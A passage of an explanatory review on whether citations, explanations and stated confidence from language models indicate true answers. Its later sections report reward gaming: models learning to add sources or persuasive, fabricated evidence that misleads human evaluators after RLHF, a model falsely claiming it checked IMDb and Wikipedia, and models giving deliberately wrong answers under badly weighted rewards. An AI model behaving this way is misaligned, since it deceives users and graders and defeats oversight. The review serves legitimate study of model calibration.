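These rates are probably too high, because Naser's software required a close match to a database record. Of the citations it counted as invented, 58.3% were near matches, and in a separate check of 75 near matches, 71 were genuine. If near matches count as real, the rates run from 9.3% to 23.8%. But the rates understate how often models invent citations from memory, because some prompts supplied a list of real papers to choose from. When the models had to recall papers themselves, they invented 74.1% of "recent" works and 55.0% of "seminal" ones, compared with 42% overall, counting near matches as invented.

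The audit also tested two ways of spotting a real citation. Naser gave each model the same prompt three times. 28.6% of the citations that appeared in only one response were real, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. Agreement between models was an even better sign. Only 16.5% of the titles that a single model cited were real, compared with 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited.

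Both differences may be smaller than they appear. A model that slightly garbles a real title will probably garble it differently the next time, so the software would record a real paper as both unrepeated and invented. And if the figures include the prompts with a list of papers, some of the agreement comes from the models copying the same list. Even so, the pattern fits what Agrawal and colleagues found with authors, which is that invented details vary while remembered ones tend to recur.

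The wording of a citation also helps predict whether it is real. A classifier given only the text of each citation in Naser's audit separated real from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.876, or 0.834 on average for models it had not been trained on. Invented citations had fewer authors and used "et al." 5% of the time, compared with 22% for real ones. *ChatGPT as Research Scientist* (2024), an older study, found that 62.4% of incomplete references were invented, compared with 14.3% of complete ones. GPT-4's output identified 84.3% of its invented references as fictional, so a reader who noticed this would have avoided most of them.

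Whether the user asked for a citation also matters. Naser's prompts without such a request told the models not to cite anything, which nearly guaranteed that the 3,030 responses would contain no invented citations. They therefore give little support to Naser's conclusion that models invent citations only on request. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, made a better comparison, with 900 questions about well-known works, obscure works and works that do not exist. Asking for citations sharply raised the rate of invention in open models that had been trained further after learning to predict text, but not in the three original models without that training. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. A citation may therefore be better evidence when the model gives it without being asked.

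### Well-known works and well-known facts

A paper's citation count roughly measures how often it appeared in a model's training data. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, used this measure to study 100 references generated by GPT-4.1, five on each of 20 topics in computer science. Niimi looked up each reference by hand and found that 15 were entirely correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were made up.

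Among the real papers, the similarity between GPT-4.1's version and the true record rose steadily with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi identifies two thresholds, one at around 90 citations, where accuracy begins to climb, and one at about 1,200, beyond which the model reproduces the record almost word for word. GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors at fairly low citation counts, but journals, volumes and page numbers required much higher ones. It hardly learned publication years at all, which is surprising given the 95.8% that Topaz and colleagues found. One possible reason is that computer science papers often appear as a preprint in one year and at a conference in the next.

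The real citations in Naser's audit were also mostly to famous works. The median citation count of these works was between 359 and about 1,130, depending on the model, compared with a typical 50 to 100 in those fields.

The same kind of exposure helps a model recall facts, as Gu and colleagues found with small models. A model therefore tends to give both a real citation and a true answer when the subject is well known, which is why naming a source could look informative in the invented example with 1,000 answers.

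Popularity may not be the full explanation. In Niimi's data, citation counts account for 56% of the variation in how accurately GPT-4.1 reproduced a reference. Some of the rest is surely noise, but some could reflect what the model happened to learn about a particular paper. A correct reference to a paper with 40 citations would then be more informative than one to a paper with 4,000, because the model is unlikely to get the less-cited paper right unless it knows that area of the literature well.

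However, a genuine citation can also accompany a false fact. A famous paper contains many obscure facts, and a model can reproduce its title, authors and page numbers while misremembering a figure from its results. The paper's popularity is therefore a poor guide to how well known a particular fact in it is, and an accurate citation could make an unreliable answer seem trustworthy.

Naboulsi's questions cover well-known and obscure works in separate groups, so they would be a good starting point for comparing equally popular facts. However, the study scored the references, not whether the answers were true.

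### What a citation means after a search

When a model cites a real paper from memory, it must have learned something about the paper, even if only its title, so the citation is a small piece of evidence about what the model knows. A model that has searched can copy the title and address from the results page, so its citation will nearly always be real but isn't evidence of what it remembers. The reader can still open the cited page and compare it with the claim.

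Such pointers usually work, but the page often does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents built on 14 different models. These agents search the web repeatedly and then write a report. For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of the links worked. All 11 closed models cited pages on the right topic at least 80% of the time. But the share of claims that the cited page supported ranged from 24% for the weakest open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5.

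When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the cited pages' support for the models' claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links worked as well as before. The researchers suggest that the models become worse at matching facts to their source pages as they retrieve more material.

Although the support rate was 24%, some of the other 76% of claims may still be true, because the language model that judged them rejected claims that the cited page left out or left unclear, as well as those it contradicted. The software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, though the agent may not have meant it to cover all of them. The models tested are also no longer the leading ones.

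The third link can fail because the answer is true. In the experiment with altered passages in *Cited but Unused*, the models' remembered answers were usually right, so they contradicted the passages cited for them. A standard automatic check of whether a passage supports a claim did not detect the contradiction. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the check rated remembered answers as better supported, on average, than answers taken from the passages.

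### Answers graded together with their citations

*ChatGPT Hallucinates when Attributing Answers* (Zuccon, Koopman and Shaik, 2023) was an early study that graded both answers and references. The researchers asked ChatGPT 160 questions from farmers and agricultural scientists, and asked for evidence. An expert judged 13.1% of the answers fully correct and 37.5% partly correct, or about 81 answers in all. Of the 450 references, 385 did not exist, and most of the 65 real ones were Wikipedia pages, whose titles are easy to guess. Answers with references had three on average, but there was less than one real reference for each answer that was at least partly correct. Many of these answers must therefore have had invented references, and a reader who rejected every answer with an invented reference would have lost much correct information.

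*NitiBench+* offers a more recent comparison, for models that had searched the law. Across the models that cited anything, answers whose citations closely matched the court's scored 2.3 points out of 10 higher than answers that cited none of the court's sections. Akarajaradwong and colleagues calculate that citations explain 13% of the variation in the answers' scores. Even this overstates the connection, because the judge could see the citations and the marking scheme rewards correct ones. Easy cases may also have produced both better citations and better reasoning. Judging whether a citation is the right one also requires knowing what the court cited. Checking only whether the cited section exists would hardly have distinguished between the leading models' answers.

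The closest evidence on answers from memory comes from *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026), which asked Claude Sonnet 5 for the magnetic order of 18 materials, meaning how the magnetic moments of their atoms line up. The model answered each question six times from memory, six times after a single literature search, and six times as an agent that could search repeatedly and read papers. An answer could include more than one order, and Sun and Peng compared each order with a key they had compiled from published work.

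Sonnet 5 gave 158 orders from memory, and 95 of them did not match the key. The researchers found no indexed paper for any of the cited titles in a quarter of the orders whose citations they could check. Of the 122 citations to papers that existed and had an abstract, 21 (17%) were to papers whose abstract contradicted the claim, and checking only that the paper existed would not have caught them.

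Only 12 of the 95 orders that did not match the key (13%) came with a supporting abstract. Calculating a likelihood ratio also requires the share among the 63 orders that did match. If half of those had one, the ratio would be about 4, higher than for "remember" judgments in people. However, checking whether an abstract supports a claim is close to checking the claim itself, so a high ratio would mostly confirm that published papers tend to be right.

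The same check was almost useless after a search. After the single search, 244 of the 255 orders that did not match the key had a supporting abstract, as did 94 of 106 with the full agent. Many of these were not false, because they described a material under high pressure or in a single layer, which the key left out. But a supporting abstract could hardly have helped anyone pick out the mismatches, since the model had taken its claims from the abstracts.

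When a model answers from memory, a citation that exists and supports the claim is probably a fairly good sign that the claim is true. A citation that merely exists is a weaker sign. Readers can't tell from the answer alone whether a citation meets either condition, and once they look it up, they can often check the fact in the source itself. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, where the model learned to name its sources, it sometimes named the correct document but gave a wrong answer, which a reader could have corrected by reading the document.

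Software could make more use of the signal, because it can easily look up thousands of titles or ask a model three times who wrote a paper. But it could also ask the original question three times and check whether the answer changes. Asking about the paper helps only if agreement on who wrote it predicts the truth of the fact better than agreement on the fact itself, or improves the prediction when the two are combined. Neither Agrawal and colleagues nor Naser tested this, because they scored only the references.

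As models improve, an invented reference may become more useful than a real one for judging whether an answer is true. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and gives a real reference with 98% of its true answers and 90% of its false ones. A real reference then has a likelihood ratio of 1.09 and raises the probability that the answer is true from 90% to just under 91%. An invented reference has a ratio of 0.2 and lowers that probability from 90% to 64%.

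## Whether detailed and coherent explanations go with true facts

An explanation gives readers less to look up than a reference does, so they tend to judge it by other qualities. A model that credits Coster and Hevesy with discovering hafnium might mention Copenhagen, the zirconium ores, the X-ray spectrum and Bohr's theory. Detail is the number of such points. Specificity is how precise each point is, so "in 1923" is more specific than "in the 1920s". An explanation is coherent if its points fit together and support the answer, and stable if the model gives much the same account when asked again.

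Detail, specificity, coherence and stability don't always occur together in an explanation. For example, ten general remarks about careful chemical analysis are long but not specific. An explanation can also have all four qualities and still be wrong, as an account of how Urbain discovered celtium could be.

### Precision and accuracy

In 1996 the psychologists Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith argued that people control the accuracy of what they report from memory by choosing what to volunteer or withhold. In 2002 they and Naomi Weinberg-Eliezer argued that people also control it by choosing how precisely to answer. A witness who isn't sure that a car was navy blue can call it dark, which is more likely to be right but less useful to the police.

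An answer that is right to the day is also right to the year and the decade, but an answer can have the right decade and the wrong year or day. Suppose a model knows the exact birth dates of 30 people out of 100, only the year for another 40, only the decade for 20 more, and nothing about the last 10. The table shows the results if it answers every question at the same level of precision, ignoring lucky guesses. The scores follow a scheme from Ellinger and Groh's *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026), which gives more credit to more precise correct answers: 1 for a day, 0.54 for a year and 0.36 for a decade.

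| Precision | Answer for Albert Einstein | Right out of 100 | Average score if errors cost nothing | Average score if each error costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 14 March 1879 | 30 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Year | 1879 | 70 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Decade | The 1870s | 90 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The year is the best choice if errors cost nothing, and the decade is best if they are expensive.

Detail is a sign of knowledge only if the model leaves out details it doesn't know. If a model gave a full date only when it knew one, a reader who saw a day and a month could be confident of the year as well. If it always gives a full date, even when it has to make up the day, the detail is no evidence that the year is right, and the day may be wrong too.

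Current small models often make up the extra detail. Ellinger and Groh asked four open models when prominent people were born and died. Ministral 3, which has 3 billion parameters, got 38.4% of the dates right, but 74.5% were right once the researchers shortened them to the year. So nearly half of its answers with the correct year gave a day or month that was wrong or that the reference data could not confirm. Shortening the dates raised accuracy from 50.0% to 83.3% for Gemma 4, which is ten times larger. Asking the models to give only as much detail as they were confident about raised accuracy less, to 39.3% for Ministral and 56.9% for Gemma.

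Training worked better for most of the models. Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers to each question and trained the model to give the most precise date or place on which at least 16 agreed. If the samples gave different days in 1879, for example, the training answer was "1879". On three other sets of questions, all four trained models gave vaguer answers more often where the original model had been less confident.

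After such training, a precise answer suggests that the model is confident, but the answer may still be false. As Ellinger and Groh point out, a model can consistently repeat a false association. If all 20 samples gave Chicago as Obama's birthplace, the method would train the model to give that answer.

Length is a poor measure of specificity. Ellinger and Groh had two people judge which answer was more precise in each of 200 pairs. The two initially agreed on only 68% of the pairs, so specificity is hard even for people to judge. For the pairs they could rank, word count matched their final decisions only modestly (a kappa of 0.38, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A study that finds no benefit from longer explanations may therefore have missed a benefit from more specific ones.

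### A quiz with AI teammates

The most direct evidence on which explanations accompany right answers comes from two quiz tournaments. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with help from 16 AI agents. Entrants in an open competition built the agents from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which are now well behind the leading models.

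In one part of each match, the agents could buzz in and answer by themselves unless their team had muted them. In the other part, a team first agreed on its own answer. It then saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of two agents, and gave a final answer. Across 1,440 recorded decisions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%, while an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time.

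One question asked for the element halfway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. One agent reasoned correctly but made an arithmetic mistake, and answered carbon with 93% confidence. The other answered nitrogen, with a clear explanation and 87% confidence. The team had already chosen nitrogen and kept it.

Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation. Software computed 49 of them, including length, readability, hedging, the presence of quotation marks and similarity to the question. GPT-4o rated the other eight on a five-point scale, such as whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, cited clues from it, and moved logically from the clues to the answer. The researchers then tested how well each feature on its own predicted whether the agent was right and which of two explanations a team would choose.

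GPT-4o's rating of how well the agent understood the question predicted with 76% accuracy whether the answer was correct. Its ratings of the use of evidence and of subject knowledge were each 74% accurate, and its rating of coherence was 72% accurate. The teams' choices depended more on superficial features. Quotation marks predicted with 70% accuracy which explanation a team chose, similarity to the question with 66% and shared words with 63%, but all three were weak predictors of correctness. The use of evidence was the only leading predictor of correctness that was also among the top predictors of the teams' choices. One team, for example, dropped its own answer for an agent's because it trusted the citation in the agent's explanation more, and the new answer was right.

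About 59% of the agents' answers were right, so the baseline for these percentages is 59%, the score from always predicting "right". The rating of understanding improved on that by about 17 points and coherence by about 13. If the prediction errors were spread evenly over right and wrong answers, the likelihood ratio would be about 3.2 for understanding (76%) and about 2.6 for coherence (72%). The ratio for "remember" judgments in ordinary recognition experiments is also about 2.6. For a team's choice between two explanations, the baseline is 50%.

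However, GPT-4o may have been grading the answers rather than the explanations. A rater that can see an answer is wrong probably won't give the explanation high marks for understanding the question, and GPT-4o must have been able to answer many of the questions, since some of the agents were built on it. The article doesn't include the rater's instructions or specify whether GPT-4o was shown the correct answers. A rater could reach 76% without reading any explanations if it could tell right answers from wrong ones on 41% of the questions and assumed all the others were right. For coherence, 31% would be enough. Knowledge of the answers could not have improved the features that software computed, and most of those features predicted correctness less well.

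If GPT-4o was mainly grading answers, its ratings resemble the outside predictions in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, where a more knowledgeable model judged answers more accurately. In that case, a reader could get the same information by asking GPT-4o the question. To test whether the explanations add anything, researchers would have to compare GPT-4o's judgments of the answer with and without the explanation.

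The tournament also leaves open whether explanations add information beyond other cues. The agents may have written better explanations for easier questions, and the analysis tested each feature separately, without controlling for difficulty or the agent's confidence. Quiz questions also contain several clues that a good explanation can cite, whereas a question like "Who discovered hafnium?" contains almost none, so an explanation of the answer has to draw on other facts from memory.

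The tournament's result on stated confidence is weaker than it first appears. One of the researchers watched recordings of the matches and noted what the teams relied on when they revised their answers. In 307 cases, the team had to choose rather than simply adopt an answer that both agents shared. Confidence decided only about 11 of these choices, and about 6 of the 11 were right, which is close to chance. Teams that relied on an explanation were right about 25 times out of 30, and those that relied on their own knowledge were right about 210 times out of 231. Eleven choices are too few to support a firm conclusion about confidence, and the sample for explanations is also small.

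The confidence scores also came from different agents. One agent may give 93% where another would give 80%, so choosing the higher score can fail even if each agent is more confident when it is right. Gor and colleagues report that confidence was a usable guide within one system, but not for comparing systems.

### What happens when models explain themselves

*Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks* (2026) seems to contradict the tournament on explanations and to go further on confidence. Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues tested open models on multiple-choice exam questions in Arabic and in English translation, and asked five of the models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher confidence went with lower accuracy, with correlations of −0.56 in Arabic and −0.50 in English.

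The article doesn't make clear what these correlations compare. If each data point is a model, they show that the more confident models were less accurate, and a correlation of −0.56 among five models could easily arise by chance. Each model could still have been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A model's confidence would be misleading only if it correlated negatively with accuracy across that model's individual answers.

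Abouzahir and colleagues also asked the five models to write an explanation of up to about 25 words before choosing an option. Accuracy rose in four of the ten comparisons (five models in two languages) and fell in the other six. It rose most for Llama 3.3 70B in Arabic, from 42.1% to 46.3%, and fell most for the medical model Meditron 3 in English, from 58.5% to 33.7%. The researchers allowed only 70 tokens for the explanation and answer together, so some models may have run out of space.

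These figures show that asking for an explanation did not reliably help the models answer correctly. The article's abstract also says that explanations correlated only weakly with correctness, but the study did not rate the explanations, so it could not measure that correlation. A model could become less accurate when asked to explain its answers and still write better explanations for its correct answers than for its wrong ones.

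The article's examples are more relevant to a reader's problem. In one, the model had to identify Gallaudet's fascia. The correct option was the deep fascia of the perineum, but the model wrote that this fascia "specifically surrounds the spermatic cord" and chose the spermatic cord. The explanation and the chosen option agree, and both are wrong, although Abouzahir and colleagues describe this as correct reasoning followed by the wrong option. In the other example, the model wrongly stated that the pterygopalatine fossa, a space behind the upper jaw, has no opening into the eye socket. Both explanations are specific and support the answers given, so a reader without medical training would have no reason to doubt them.

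An explanation can also be flawed when the answer is right. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-70B evidence about related and neighbouring languages and asked it to predict grammatical and sound features of a language. Five people checked 180 of its explanations and judged that 20.9% contradicted the evidence on average, though they often disagreed about which ones. Only about 7% of the answers were wrong, so at least two-thirds of the contradictory explanations must have come with right answers.

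Stated confidence predicted accuracy much better in this experiment. Llama was right 64% of the time when it reported low confidence, 96% with medium confidence and 100% with high confidence. But Llama was working from supplied evidence, and judging how strongly evidence supports an answer may be easier than judging how well one remembers a fact.

Written reasoning can make errors both less common and harder to detect. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, asked small and mid-sized open models to answer either directly or after reasoning in steps. On a set of science questions, reasoning raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 90.5% to 97.7%. But the probability the model assigned to its answer separated correct answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROC falling from 0.86 to 0.77.

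One of their examples is the question of when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The model answered "during the summer" both with and without reasoning, but the right answer is early January. An error-detection method flagged the direct answer as highly suspicious. When the model first wrote about the Earth's orbit in numbered steps, the method gave the same wrong answer only an average suspicion score.

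The AUROC fell in 440 (57%) of 768 combinations of models, questions, prompts and detection methods. It fell most for methods in which a model assesses its own answer, and less for methods that compare repeated answers.

Some of this loss could be a side effect of the improvement. If reasoning corrects the errors a model was least sure about, the remaining errors will be the ones it makes confidently, which are harder to detect with any measure of confidence. But this can't fully explain the loss. Cheng and colleagues found that, on science questions one model still got wrong after reasoning, the model had often given its answers low probabilities without reasoning but gave them mostly high probabilities with it.

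A model that writes an explanation before its answer can be influenced by that explanation, so a fluent argument for a wrong answer can make the model more confident in it. This weakens the case for treating explanations as a sign of accuracy. It also means that the explanation and the confidence score are not independent evidence, and a reader who counts both will be too sure of the answer.

### Explanations that lead to the same answer

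A single explanation may sound convincing by luck, so some researchers have compared several. Agrawal and colleagues tested whether details are stable by asking a model three times who wrote a paper. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, tested whether different explanations led a model to the same answer.

Their method, designed for multiple-choice questions, has the model write five explanations and estimate how likely each one is to follow logically from the question. The software then puts each explanation into the prompt and reads the probability the model gives each option. It averages these probabilities, giving more weight to explanations the model rated more likely to follow. Confidence is high if most of the explanations point to the same option, and low if they point to different ones.

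For GPT-4-turbo, this method gave an average AUROC of 0.859 over five sets of questions. The best alternative, which counted how often the model reached the same answer after reasoning, scored 0.801. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the difference was small (0.802 compared with 0.789).

The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the explanations contained more information than the answers. With five samples, counting matching answers can produce only a few confidence levels, so right and wrong answers often tie. Becker and Soatto's method averages probabilities, so it can make much finer distinctions. In the eyewitness studies, witnesses' words similarly looked more useful when the numerical scale was coarse.

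Most of the benefit seems to come from stability rather than from the model's judgment of coherence. In a test with GPT-3.5-turbo, weighting the explanations equally gave an average AUROC of 0.805, while weighting them by the model's ratings of their logic gave 0.811.

Becker and Soatto found some difference in coherence between explanations of right and wrong answers. They had GPT-3.5-turbo explain both known correct and known incorrect answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. The probability of the wording, which roughly measures fluency, hardly separated the two groups. The model's own ratings of whether the explanation followed from the question were more useful, because some explanations of wrong answers received distinctly low ratings. A very low rating therefore suggested that the answer was wrong, but a high rating didn't rule that out. Becker and Soatto had assigned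 the wrong answers, and a model may be worse at defending an assigned answer than one it produced itself.

The method was least useful for GPT-3.5-turbo on short questions. On a set of everyday general knowledge questions, the method did slightly worse than using the probability of the answer. This suggests it may not help much with recalled facts, because a question such as "Who discovered hafnium?" is even shorter and usually requires no reasoning.

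Two later papers apply the idea of stability beyond explanations. *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence from how stable its internal activations are when they are slightly changed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes that a good confidence score should stay the same when an answer's wording changes but its meaning does not, and should change when the meaning does. A score that rises merely because a model adds a persuasive phrase would not meet the first condition.

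Stable explanations are unlikely to expose associated errors, because a model could repeat the same true details about Obama's career in Chicago every time.

### How listeners judge an explanation

An explanation helps readers judge an answer only if they respond to qualities that go with accuracy. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that longer explanations made people trust a model's answers more, even though the answers were no more accurate.

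People have similar difficulties with human witnesses. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, showed 487 Americans videos of people who had picked a laptop thief from a lineup and then answered questions about their choice. Each participant saw two correct and two mistaken identifications. Participants believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the mistaken ones. Their belief therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which made it informative but far from reliable.

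The more successful participants paid attention to what witnesses said about how well they had seen the thief, how hard the choice had been and how good they were at remembering strangers. Participants who relied on other aspects of the statements, such as the level of detail, tended to make poorer judgments. These findings come from an exploratory analysis of the words participants used to explain their decisions. Participants were not significantly more accurate when warned that confident witnesses can be wrong, or when given typical accuracy rates for witnesses with low, medium and high confidence.

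Readers of a model's answer could give more weight to an admission such as "I'm not sure of the year" than to the number of facts in the explanation. This would help only if the model made such admissions more often when it was wrong, which varies between models.

Listeners can also be too sceptical of a reason. Chad Dodson and David Dobolyi found in 2015 that people interpret "I'm very sure" as expressing less confidence when the witness adds a reason such as "I remember his nose", which is called the featural justification effect. CONCEPT Professional Training's *Contextual information influences lineup identification statements* summarises two experiments on the effect from 2017 by Daniella Cash and Sean Lane. The reason lowered participants' ratings when other people in the lineup shared the feature, but not when only the chosen person had it.

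In the experiment that Sauerland and colleagues describe, confidence predicted accuracy well for witnesses who mentioned a facial feature. A witness may remember much more of the face and mention the nose only because it is easy to put into words. Listeners' doubts about such a witness seem sensible, because a nose that everyone shares can't identify anyone, but they may lead listeners to discount a confident statement in some cases where confidence is a good guide. A language model's brief or awkward reason could similarly make a reader doubt a correct answer.

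Listeners' existing beliefs also affect which answers they accept. In the quiz tournament, a team sometimes began with a wrong answer that one agent shared, while the other agent had the right one. Teams failed to adopt the right answer in 20 of these 31 cases. When at least one agent was right and neither supported the team's wrong answer, teams failed to adopt the right answer only 2% of the time. Readers may therefore give less scrutiny to an explanation that supports what they already think than to a competing one.

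Developers often use language models to grade answers at a scale that people could not manage. When a model explains its own answer before judging it, the explanation can make it more confident in a wrong answer. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a model got the title of Walter Matthau's first film wrong. When asked to answer in steps, it wrote that its answer was based on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia", although it had consulted neither, and its stated certainty in the wrong answer rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling would have given some warning, because the model named the right film, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 further answers in one test and 1 of 20 in another.

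## Whether the signal survives being rewarded

A grader who likes to see sources might have given a high score to the wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film, because the model claimed to rely on IMDb and Wikipedia. Developers use such scores in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model answers many questions, a person or program scores each response, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A stated reason that predicts accuracy before this training may stop predicting it afterwards, because the model can learn to give the reason whether or not it knows the answer. Earning a reward in this way, without the quality the reward was meant to encourage, is called gaming.

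### How a cue loses its value

In the invented example with 1,000 answers, 82% of the answers with a source were true, compared with 58% of those without one. A grader seeing this might reasonably prefer answers with sources. But if every source earns a point, the model scores highest by adding a source to every answer. Suppose training first adds sources to half of the answers that lacked them, equally often for true and false answers, and then to the rest.

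| Stage of training | True answers with a source | False answers with a source | Sourced answers that are true | Likelihood ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 59% | 30% | 82% | 1.95 | 0.64 |
| Halfway | 79% | 65% | 74% | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| After | 100% | 100% | 70% | 1 | 0.5 |

The model is right 70% of the time throughout, so the reward has not made it more accurate. Halfway through, a missing source still lowers the odds that an answer is true by as much as before, with a likelihood ratio of 0.59, but only 250 answers lack one, down from 500. By the end, every answer gives a source, and a reader who still relied on the original figures would give each one an 82% chance of being true.

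The same could happen to any reason a model can give without knowing the answer. Pauses and hedges predicted errors in the eyewitness experiments, but nobody rewarded the witnesses for speaking smoothly.

### Training on human approval

People can't score every response during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate people's ratings. The reward model also picks up people's biases. In 2024 Jixuan Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that express high confidence. Training a language model on those scores would teach it to sound sure.

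In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's judgment. They had a small Llama 2 model answer questions about long stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. They then trained the model with a reward model and asked 35 people to judge its answers from before and after training. These people had the story, but only three minutes for each question.

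Training barely changed how often the model was right, but it made people approve of its answers more often. With a reward model based on general preferences between chatbots, people accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. With one based on ratings of this task, the figure rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, and the evaluators' judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

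Training also changed the arguments. The model made up evidence both before and after training, but the earlier evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, while the later evidence included plausible statistics. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, such arguments were more consistent, so they had less of the incoherence that had helped people spot wrong answers.

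However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that it cut stories of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500 during training. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could score an argument only on how plausible it sounded.

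Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time with full stories. They also used a newer Llama model and had it reason in writing before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or the training with the task-specific reward model. Nor did they repeat a separate experiment on computer programs, in which people had also accepted more wrong answers after training.

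Wen and colleagues' reply appears in the LessWrong forum version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They argued that many developers lack computing power and so have to shorten texts, and that withholding the story from the reward model was meant to imitate people who have no time to read a long document.

The critique weakens the original experiment as evidence about ordinary training, but the flawed version resembles the problem with recalled facts. A grader who can't look up a closed-book answer about hafnium is in the same position as a reward model without the story, and a model that never learned who discovered hafnium is like one that received only the first page. When both are true, the model can raise its score only by arguing persuasively. When the grader can check the answer, being right also raises the score, as it did after the repairs.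 Wen and colleagues also trained a model with a reward for actually being correct, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

A developer who knows the right answers to the training questions can base the reward on them directly. A proper scoring rule does this for stated probabilities. The reward is highest, on average, when the model states the probability it actually assigns to an answer being correct. The best-known example is the Brier score, a squared-error rule that Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

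Suppose a model thinks its answer has a probability *p* of being right but states a probability *q*. The rule deducts (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. The average penalty is therefore

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p* − 2*pq* + *q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model's choice of *q* affects only the first term, (*q* − *p*)², which is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. If a model assigns a 70% chance to being right, its expected loss under that estimate is 0.21 if it states 70%, 0.25 if it states 50% or 90%, and 0.30 if it states 100%.

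Squaring matters because a model would learn to exaggerate if the penalty were just the distance between the stated probability and the result. The model's expected penalty would then be 0.42 for honestly stating 70% but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

An honest probability can only reflect differences that the model can detect. If a model couldn't tell its true answers from its associated errors at all, the rule would reward it most for giving both the same probability, and those probabilities wouldn't help anyone find the errors.

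The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), creates another problem. It is zero when *p* is 1, but also when *p* is 0, so a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The method in Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, prevents this by adding 1 point for a right answer. The average reward is then

*p* − (*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

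An honest model's expected reward is now *p*², which rises with the probability *p* that its answer is right. A model therefore gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence truthfully.

If the squared-error penalty counts twice as much as the reward for correctness, a model that honestly reports its confidence *p* has an expected reward of *p*(2*p* − 1), which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. On those questions, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence scores zero, so it beats an honest attempt on average.

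Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, observed this in training. When they rewarded a small Qwen model only for low squared error, its accuracy fell almost to zero. When they also rewarded correctness but doubled the squared-error penalty, accuracy hardly changed on one set of maths problems and collapsed on another. On a reading test with some passages missing, the model answered 53% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones correctly, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. With the penalty at its normal weight, accuracy was close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness.

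### Trained confidence on unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and maths.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used closed-book trivia questions and a different proper scoring rule, which gives log *q* for a right answer and log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. This rule punishes false certainty more severely. The penalty for a wrong answer is twice as large at 99% confidence as at 90%, and it grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%, so a fixed bonus for correctness may not be enough to prevent deliberate errors. The researchers avoided this problem by having Llama-3-8B write its answer first, treating that answer as fixed, and rewarding only the confidence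 score that followed.

In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, in percentage points.

| Study and test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni, trivia (same kind as in training) | 0.59 | 0.86 | 35 | 2 |
| Bani-Harouni, medical exam | 0.51 | 0.66 | 45 | 11 |
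| Bani-Harouni, common sense | 0.54 | 0.64 | 28 | 29 |
| Damani, several passages (same kind as in training) | 0.54 | 0.69 | 53 | 3 |
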